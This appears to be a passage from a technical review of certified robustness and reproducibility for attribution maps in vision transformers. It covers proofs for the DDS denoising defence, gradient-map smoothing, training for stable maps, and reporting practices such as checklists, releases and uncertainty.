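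$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The divergence between two lists is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. It also depends on which list comes first. For $\alpha = 2$, the divergence of (0.8, 0.2) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.31, and in the other direction it is 0.45.

A network that returned the same attention vector and class for every image would satisfy both conditions, which supports the objection from Kurek and colleagues that the conditions describe robustness rather than faithfulness. Kurek and colleagues contrast the definition with three criteria (proximity, connectedness and stability) that they call the broadly accepted definition of faithfulness. That overstates their case a little, because the paper they cite, by Laugel and colleagues (2019), is about counterfactual explanations, which describe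 how an input would have to change to get a different prediction.

Hu's team tests only stability because they define faithfulness as completeness plus stability and consider self-attention already complete, meaning that it covers everything relevant to the prediction. But attention weights leave out the value vectors, so self-attention may not be complete, and an attention vector may be stable and still explain the prediction incorrectly.

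### Where the guarantee comes from

The guarantee depends on the added noise and would hold for any denoiser. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $R$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Once both have received Gaussian noise, the Rényi divergence between the two noisy versions is at most $\alpha R^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Nothing computed from the noisy images alone can have a larger divergence, and that includes the denoised image, the attention vector and the predicted class. The condition on the class probabilities therefore holds if

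$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}$$

More noise hides the difference between the images better and so protects a larger radius.

To prove the overlap condition, the averaged attention vector has to be treated as a probability distribution. If one patch is picked at random from each noisy copy, with the attention weights as probabilities, then over many copies the chance of picking a given patch equals its average attention weight. The same divergence limit therefore applies to the averaged vector. The overlap condition holds if the noise keeps the divergence below the smallest value that could push more than the permitted number of patches out of the top $k$.

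This reasoning covers any map with non-negative scores that add up to one, if the code averages the map over the noise. It would cover a rescaled Transformer Attribution (TA) map, but not the maximum over a few maps, as in the implementation notes.

### Disputes over the proofs

Kurek and colleagues checked the $\ell_2$ theorems and could not verify either of the two they examined in its original form. One theorem states that the predicted class cannot change if

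$$\gamma \le -\log(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2m), \qquad m = \left(\frac{p_1^{1-\alpha} + p_2^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest class probabilities and $m$ is a type of average of the two (for $\alpha = 2$, the harmonic mean). They replace "at most" with "less than". With $\alpha = 2$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the limit is 0.446, exactly the divergence of a tied prediction, (0.5, 0.5), from the original. At equality, then, the top class may no longer be unique. The correction is right but has no practical effect. Their written counterexample also uses the underlying lemma backwards: the lemma derives a large divergence from a changed class, and they infer a changed class from a small divergence.

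Both papers make a more serious error in that lemma by using the original prediction as the first argument of the divergence. If an attack moves the prediction from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.49, 0.51), the class changes, yet the divergence in the printed order is only 0.325, below the limit of 0.446. In the reverse order it is 0.470, which correctly exceeds the limit. The Gaussian bound is the same in both orders, so swapping the arguments fixes the result without shrinking the protected radius.

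The proof for the top-$k$ condition has a similar history. Hu and colleagues set out to minimise the divergence over vectors that keep the required overlap, but the proof requires vectors that violate it. Kurek's team objected and substituted a formula from Liu and colleagues (2021), whose work on certified maps had inspired the original proof. Both formulas seem usable. For attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the original gives 0.31 and the replacement 0.45, and each is the correct minimum for one order of the divergence's two arguments.

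Kurek and colleagues reject the term $\alpha R^2/(2\gamma)$ because the proof attributes it to "utility robustness", which is undefined. This objection is less convincing, because the definition's condition on the class probabilities requires the term, and "utility robustness" is just another name for that condition. Their revised theorem replaces the term with one that preserves the predicted class, which the definition doesn't require.

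The revised theorem also states the noise condition backwards. It requires $\sigma^2$ to be at most the larger of two terms, but its derivation requires $\sigma^2$ to exceed both, so "at most" should be "at least". As printed, the theorem would certify a model with no noise at all. The paper misquotes the original condition in the same way.

### A guarantee about 550 times too small

Rearranging the noise condition gives $R \le \sigma\sqrt{2\gamma/\alpha}$. With $\sigma = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius is 0.022. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 5.7 levels, or 32 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

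The attack in the experiments can change each colour value by up to 8/255. If all $d$ values change by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is $\sqrt{d}$ times that amount, so the guaranteed $\ell_\infty$ radius is $0.022/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.015/255. This is some 550 times smaller than the attack's limit. The paper's algorithm divides by $d$ where the theorem implies $\sqrt{d}$, which makes the radius another 388 times smaller.

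Changing the settings doesn't extend the guarantee to 8/255. Even if the smoothed network is 99.9% sure of one of two classes, the guarantee only has to preserve the class, and $\alpha$ is chosen optimally, the radius is still about 150 times too small. With the original settings, covering 8/255 would take noise with a standard deviation of 17 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make any image unrecognizable. Hu and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise is already close to optimal for both norms, so other noise would hardly help. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, however, the bound has $\sqrt{d}$ in the denominator in the printed theorem but in the numerator in the proof.

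Hu's team also tested the radius by attacking the smoothed model directly. They found adversarial examples for 23% of images at 1.5 times the guaranteed radius and for 64% at twice the radius, and took this as evidence that the bound is tight. These success rates are hard to reconcile with their main result. On the 47 images in their comparison of defences, DDS still classified 83% correctly at 8/255, even though a perturbation of that size can have an $\ell_2$ length of about 12. Either the direct test used much more noise, or the main attack didn't compute its gradients through the denoiser.

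### Noise or denoising?

According to the theory, the noise protects the prediction and the denoiser is optional, but the comparison of defences suggests the opposite. Here is the accuracy on those 47 images.

| Defence | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise only | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DiffPure, an older diffusion defence | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| DDS | 89% | 87% | 83% |

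Adding noise without denoising protected one image at a radius of 4/255 and none at 8/255. Nearly all the measured benefit therefore seems to come from the diffusion model, which the guarantee does not cover.

Noise had a much larger effect in the separate test of DDS's components. In the positive perturbation test, where lower is better, the area was 38.1% with neither component, 21.4% with noise alone, 18.5% with denoising alone and 15.3% with both. An undefended model kept 92.1% accuracy in that test, so the attack used there must have differed from the one in the table.

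### DDS with six attribution methods

Hu and colleagues presented DDS as a plug-in for any attribution method but tested it only with TA. Kurek and colleagues added it to all five baselines and to Attribution Rollout. The scores are for ImageNet-Segmentation under the default PGD attack, first without DDS and then with it.

| Method | ViT, pixel accuracy | ViT, mIoU | DeiT, pixel accuracy | DeiT, mIoU |
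|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.36 |
| TA | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.46 → 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.45 → 0.61 |

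On the ViT, DDS improved every method except LRP, whose scores hardly changed. On DeiT, it greatly improved TA and Attribution Rollout but made raw attention clearly worse. The paper's summary incorrectly states that LRP was the only baseline that improved, which is close to the opposite of the results.

Kurek's team suggest that DDS helps methods that use gradients. The DeiT results fit this, since only raw attention, Rollout and LRP gained nothing. But on the ViT, Rollout gained as much as TA, 0.04 in pixel accuracy and 0.06 in mIoU, although it uses no gradients, even in the version that multiplies relevance instead of attention weights.

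A change in the predicted class might explain more. Under PGD, TA may produce a map for the wrong class, and if DDS restores the prediction, TA again explains the object in the picture. Raw attention has no target class to restore, and LRP's maps barely depend on the target class. Rollout's gain on the ViT would still need a separate explanation, unless the code used the relevance version, which starts from a class. This could be tested by attacking the images, leaving out DDS and computing TA for the true class. If the score came close to 0.77 on the ViT, the repaired prediction would account for most of the gain.

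Another control is missing, because Kurek and colleagues list no DDS scores for unattacked images. Without an attack or DDS, TA scored 0.80 on the ViT, so DDS recovered a little over half of the loss caused by the attack. But combining two maps may smooth out speckle and raise the score even without an attack.

### The cost in time and accuracy

Kurek and colleagues ran TA over the 4,276 images on half of an A100 GPU. Adding DDS increased the run time from 3,388 to 36,494 seconds, or from 0.8 to 8.5 seconds per image. The DDS run used two noisy copies of each image, so each copy added about 3.9 seconds, 12 times the 0.32 seconds that Hu and colleagues reported.

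Slower hardware and processing one image at a time could explain part of the difference. The two teams may also have run different denoisers. A total of 3.9 seconds for 45 passes is about 0.09 seconds per pass, which is plausible, whereas the original timings look like they cover a single pass.

Hu's team called DDS efficient and promising for large-scale use. Kurek's team disagree, because DDS gained only a few points under attack. They estimated that emissions rose from 98 to 471 grams of CO₂ for the TA run and from 38 to 617 grams for raw attention. Energy readings varied a lot between runs of equal length, so running time is the better measure. Kurek's team propose smaller denoisers trained to imitate the large one, and schedules with only three to five steps.

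DDS also costs some accuracy when nobody attacks the model. Hu and colleagues measured these accuracies on clean ImageNet images.

| Noise level | ViT | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DDS | 85.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| 2/255 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| 5/255 | 84.8% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| 10/255 | 79.6% | 80.9% | 81.3% |

The default level of 8/255 is missing, but the loss there is probably between the losses at 5/255 and 10/255, in the range of half a point to six points. The small improvement at 2/255 is puzzling because $t^* = 0$ for that level in the timing table, which suggests that the denoiser did nothing.

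### Certified smoothing of gradient maps

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, had already derived a guarantee for maps averaged over noise. It applies to any map $h$ with values between 0 and 1. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest value of the averaged map, $\rho$ the $\ell_2$ radius of the attack and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If

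$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$.

For $K = 10$ and $i = 8$, the test compares the 8th pixel with the 12th. If it succeeds, no attack within the radius can move a pixel ranked 12th or lower above any of the top eight. If such a pixel enters the top ten, the original top eight must all be there too. If none enters, the new top ten comes from the original top eleven and includes at least nine of the original ten.

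The gap between the two values has to be wide. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.03$, a pixel with an average of 0.90 is certain to stay above pixels with averages up to 0.75. Estimating the averages from a limited number of noisy copies widens the required gap. Levine and colleagues calculate that 50 copies, the number usually recommended for SmoothGrad, give an error margin of 0.395 on each value for a full-sized image, so the top pixel would need a lead of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the margin falls to 0.031, and the pixel at 0.90 can be certified to stay above those up to about 0.67. By the same formula, two copies, the number used in the reproduction of DDS, give a margin above 1 even for a map of only 196 patches, so they can't certify anything.

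SmoothGrad, with each gradient map scaled to a maximum of 1, did not produce useful guarantees even with 8,192 noisy copies of the image. Levine and colleagues therefore proposed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the top share of pixels in each copy's gradient map, for example 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. Each pixel's score is the fraction of copies in which it made the top group. Leading pixels score close to 1 and most others close to 0, so the gaps between scores are large enough for the test to give useful guarantees.

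Scoring each pixel by how often its gradient ranks in the top 10% across noisy copies of an image discards information about the gradient's size. A pixel that narrowly makes the top 10% every time scores 1, and so does one with a gradient a hundred times larger. The maps looked about as good as SmoothGrad's to Levine and colleagues, but they are a different kind of explanation because SmoothGrad averages the gradients themselves. The method is also slow. At 32 milliseconds per gradient, 8,192 copies take more than four minutes per image unless the GPU processes many at once.

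Their ImageNet certificates use an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.03, only slightly larger than the 0.022 for DDS. Certified smoothing also gives no guarantee against an attack that changes every pixel by 8/255.

### Training the network for stable maps

Training can reduce the curvature that lets a gradient map change while the model's output stays the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compares several ways to do this, including using a high learning rate, which adds no computation.

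For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta c$. When $\eta c$ exceeds 2, the weight overshoots further at every step. Training therefore can't settle at a minimum whose curvature $c$ is above $2/\eta$, a limit that falls as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine this with earlier results that link curvature in the weights to curvature in the input. Their theorem predicts that higher learning rates lead to lower input curvature on average, assuming that training has nearly converged and that a certain signal-to-noise ratio inside the network doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits.

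The main experiment trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It measured sensitivity by attacking 500 images and recording the distance between each image's gradient maps before and after the attack, with both maps scaled to length 1. A distance of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
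|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

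The penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss, which made training about four times slower. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights where nearby weights also have a low loss. The high learning rate nearly matched the penalty on accuracy and did slightly better on sensitivity, without slowing training.

The gradient penalty, adversarial training and the high learning rate improved both accuracy and stability on both networks, although adversarial training gained only one point of accuracy. But the comparison favors the high learning rate, which was 0.5 for ResNet-50, while every other method used 0.005 because some of them diverge at higher rates. The jump in accuracy from 77% to 83% suggests that the ordinary baseline was poorly tuned. Adversarial training used a radius of 0.0001 on ResNet-50, hundreds of times below the usual 8/255, so its result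 is weak evidence about adversarial training at full strength. The attack was also only loosely an explanation attack, because its penalty for changing the output had a weight of 0.0001, too small to keep the prediction from changing.

The results vary across datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty raised the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.57, while the high learning rate lowered it to 0.24. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a small ViT only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

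Replacing ReLU with a smooth function after training gave a perfect stability score on ResNet-50 but reduced accuracy to chance. Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed using the smoothed network only to compute the map, while the original network still made the prediction. But the map then describes the smoothed network, which could not classify in this experiment.

### Attention maps that are stable because they are blank

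The gains for gradient maps did not carry over to attention maps. The next table gives their sensitivity on Imagenette for standard softmax attention and for kernelised attention, which does not force the weights to add up to one. The last row is the average entropy of the attention weights, which reaches its maximum of 5.27 when attention is spread evenly over all tokens.

| Map | Softmax, low learning rate | Softmax, high learning rate | Kernelised, low learning rate | Kernelised, high learning rate |
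|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Entropy | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.22 |

With softmax attention, the high learning rate made Rollout almost three times as sensitive. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this through entropy. If attention can concentrate on one of two patches, an attack can move it from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but if it has to stay at (0.5, 0.5), an attack can't move it at all. A high learning rate lets attention concentrate, so an attack can change it more.

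With kernelised attention, raw attention and Rollout maps were more stable at a high learning rate than at a low one. The researchers conclude that kernelised attention restores the benefit of a high learning rate, but both maps were still less stable than with softmax at a low learning rate, and the map that combines attention with gradients became less stable. The benefit also appeared with only one activation function, and a transformer with kernelised attention can't reuse existing pretrained weights.

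The entropy row gives reason to doubt that the most stable softmax maps are useful. At 5.26 out of 5.27, the attention was almost perfectly even, so the maps were nearly blank. Adversarial training raised the entropy to 5.27 and made raw attention and Rollout even more stable, at 0.10 each. Here the maps seem to have gained stability by losing information about the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare accuracy, sensitivity and the resources needed for training, none of which measures faithfulness. A removal test on the same networks would show whether the sharper, less stable maps identify the patches that the prediction depends on.

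## What a study must report to be reproducible

Kurek and colleagues could largely repeat the 2021 scores from public code, but not the 2024 scores, for which they lacked most of the scripts. Journals and conferences have several programmes meant to prevent this, but these mostly check general research practice and leave it to authors to report the details that change attribution scores, such as the layer and the relevance rule.

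### Certification and the reproducibility challenge

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) awards its Reproducibility Certification to papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work and that also add something substantial, such as new baselines or analysis. The certification applies to the reproduction, so the one Changlani and colleagues received doesn't validate the scores in the 2024 study.

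According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the journal could reject a class report that reruns a paper's experiments without producing generalisable insights. That policy is understandable, but plain reruns can be very informative in this field. Kurek's team found how much LRP depends on the code by running an old test twice, and published the finding as part of a larger study.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began at ICLR in 2018 and is an official track of NeurIPS 2026. The organisers say in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that they value failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. The journal TMLR must first accept a paper, and the organisers then check mainly that it fits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* recommends sharing code but doesn't require it. The track only accepts reproductions of claims published since 2025, so a third attempt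 to reproduce the 2024 vision transformer result would not qualify.

There is little evidence that reproducibility programmes improve research. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) described the 2019 NeurIPS programme, which combined a challenge, a code policy and a checklist, and found no conclusive evidence that it made papers better. They also cite Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 papers, in which 85% of results held up when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, so the difference probably overstates the effect of their help.

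### Checklists

Authors use conference checklists to state whether their paper contains certain information. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes items for the exact number of runs, a clear definition of each measure, the variation in the results, the computing infrastructure, and a table of results with the command that produces them. Enforcing the item on measures would have caught the 2024 study's undefined classification accuracy column. But an author can truthfully report a clear description of the algorithm by printing the Grad-CAM formula, even though the formula doesn't specify which layer was used or which class was explained.

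Checklist answers are also self-reported. In 2019, about 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist verifies "intention, not execution".

Studies disagree on whether checklists improve reporting. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found that authors reported eight of ten items more often than in earlier papers. However, they compared self-reported answers with a manual check of 50 earlier papers, which probably exaggerates the gain.

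Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven kinds of information. They compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced its checklist or reproducibility guideline. Improvement sped up in 15 of 35 cases, which is no better than chance. The test is fairly harsh because some items had little room left to improve and the period after ICML's checklist covers only two years. Hardware reporting was the only item that improved faster at every conference, but hardware is one of the less likely causes of a large gap in attribution scores when the weights are fixed.

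NeurIPS has since extended its question about error bars. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" and quotes the 2024 wording, which asks authors to state which factors of variability the error bars capture. This addition is useful for attribution studies because a "±" may describe variation between images, random seeds or trained models. Authors can still decline to give error bars. NeurIPS (2022) accepted "no" if the author justified it, for example by the amount of computation required.

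Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used a newer kind of checklist, in which authors filled in one row for every table and figure with the command, expected output, tolerance and runtime. An AI agent then checked the code of 36 papers, and human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to such a request, so code that runs may need correcting. Authors responded and reviewers closed all 20 requests, though some results remained only partly verified.

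### Quantus and Captum

Captum is a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, and Quantus is a library of metrics for scoring the maps those methods produce. Two teams that call the same version of a function with the same settings use the same formula, which removes one source of disagreement. Researchers still have to judge whether those settings suit the experiment.

Nishankar and colleagues used Captum for gradient and perturbation methods, a separate library for Grad-CAM, their own code for attention-based methods, and Quantus for the metrics. Captum's LRP could not run on any of their eight networks because each contained an unsupported module. A common implementation of LRP would be particularly valuable because Kurek's team found that the choice of code affected LRP more than any other method they measured.

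The benchmark also shows how a default setting can affect a result. Its faithfulness correlation removed 224 pixels at a time because that is the Quantus default. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, that setting would remove 22% of the pixels, which is a very different test. Nishankar and colleagues also cut the number of repetitions from the default 100 to 20 to save time, which more than doubles the chance variation in the correlation.

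### Scoring a method with and without an attack

The following protocol measures what an attack does to a method's score while keeping everything else the same.

1. Reproduce a published unattacked score with the same weights and images, such as the 79.70% pixel accuracy of Transformer Attribution (TA). If the new score is off by more than a few hundredths of a point, find the cause before running any attack.
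2. Record the predicted class and its probability for every clean image.
3. Run the attack and save the attacked images as floating-point numbers. PGD's random start usually leaves colour values between whole levels, and an ordinary image file would round them.
4. Compute the clean and attacked maps in one codebase, for a stated class. After a prediction attack, compute one map for the class predicted on the clean image and another for the new prediction.
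5. Save the raw maps before any ReLU, scaling, enlargement or thresholding.
6. Score both sets with the same script and subtract the scores image by image.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with random noise of the same maximum size, to see how much of the change needs an attack at all.

In step 4, the map for the original class shows the effect of the attack when the class being explained stays the same, while the map for the new prediction is what a user would see. The comparison in step 6 can show changes that an average hides. If one image's pixel accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the mean stays at 0.7 although both maps changed a lot.

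A prediction attack doesn't depend on the attribution method, so the same attacked images can be used to test every method on a given network. An explanation attack needs a new set of images for each method. A study of a defence such as DDS also needs attribution maps from clean images with the defence switched on, and an attack that computes its gradients through the defence.

### What to release

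| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A library update can replace the weights behind a model's name |
| List of images | A different sample has a different average |
| Attack code | "PGD at 8/255" leaves the step size and starting point open |
| Explained class | An attack can change which class the map explains |
| Layer, and the point inside it | Grad-CAM on a ViT is blank at one point and usable at another |
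| Relevance rules | A different rule raised LRP's pixel accuracy by 15.7 points |
| Normalisation | Absolute values make evidence against a class look like support |
| Threshold, with the rule for ties | Every pixel of an empty map equals the mean |
| Fill value | Black and white fills can rank two maps in opposite orders |
| Library and driver versions | An update can change a default or a numerical routine |
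| Random seeds | They set the attack's starting points and any added noise |
| Hardware | Processors add numbers in different orders |
| Scores for each image | Other teams can find outliers and compute their own intervals |

The attacked images and raw attribution maps are small enough to publish. A floating-point colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 0.6 megabytes, so the 4,276 attacked images of ImageNet-Segmentation would need 2.6 gigabytes. A raw 14-by-14 map takes less than a kilobyte, or 3.4 megabytes for the whole dataset. If a licence forbids republishing the photographs, the team can release only the perturbations and the preprocessing code. But such releases are rare. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 4% of AI studies had shared their raw outcomes.

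Untidy code is still worth releasing. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) fully or partly reproduced six of seven highly cited studies that shared code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. How well the code was documented made no apparent difference. The sample is small, but it suggests that authors should publish the scripts they used instead of waiting for a cleaner version.

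AI agents also reproduce papers more often when code, data and weights are all available. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with all three, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. Papers with full releases may also be easier to reproduce for other reasons, so the missing files may not explain the whole difference.

### Which uncertainty to report

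Rerunning a deterministic method with fixed weights on the same images involves no sampling error. Both teams behind the 1.5-point Grad-CAM gap scored the same 4,276 images, so the gap must come from the code, the settings or the machine, and a confidence interval over images can't explain it. If the attack or the method uses random numbers, the team should repeat the run with several seeds and report how much the average varies between them.

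A claim about new images does need an interval over images. Suppose, hypothetically, that pixel accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 between images. The standard error of the mean is then

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{4276}} \approx 0.003$$

and a 95% interval extends about 0.006 either side of the mean. It covers only new images of the same kind, so an interval from ImageNet photographs says nothing about X-rays.

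For the effect of an attack, the relevant quantity is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. If clean and attacked scores both have a standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $r$, this is

$$s_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.8$, the result is 0.126, and the standard error of the mean change is 0.0019. Treating the two sets of images as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.0043, more than twice as large. This is a further reason to save scores for each image, since $r$ can't be calculated from the averages alone.

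The formula works for scores that average over images. If the code pools the pixels of all images before computing mIoU, the team can use a bootstrap instead. They draw 4,276 images at random, allowing repeats, and recompute mIoU, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For max-sensitivity, the study should also report the median, because one image can dominate the mean.

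To show that a training method produces more stable maps, a study needs to test several trained models. Suppose five models trained with different seeds have mean scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.70. Their average is 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the 95% interval for the training method is about 0.685 to 0.735. This interval is four times as wide as the interval over images in the example above. Adding more images would barely narrow it, because most of the variation comes from training.

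### What standardisation can't fix

A shared library can lead a whole field to use the same arbitrary setting. If every team removed 224 pixels because that is the default in Quantus, their results might agree well but provide little evidence about faithfulness. Reporting results for the default and at least one other setting would show whether the conclusion depends on the default.

Full reruns are also slow. Kurek's team needed about ten hours of GPU time to score TA with DDS once, so five seeds would take more than two days. Publishing per-image scores allows a much faster check. With the same weights, attacked images and seeds, each score should match almost exactly, so a second team could rerun 20 images in about three minutes and detect any difference in code that affects most maps. Rare failures require a larger sample. If 3.7% of maps were empty, a random sample of 20 would miss all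 of them 47% of the time, while a sample of 100 would miss them all only about 2% of the time.

Teams that use the same code will also repeat its mistakes. Testing the code on a small map with known scores can expose some of these mistakes before the main experiment. On the first eight-pixel map from the mask-scoring example, a script that left out the true negatives would return a pixel accuracy of 0.25 instead of 0.75.
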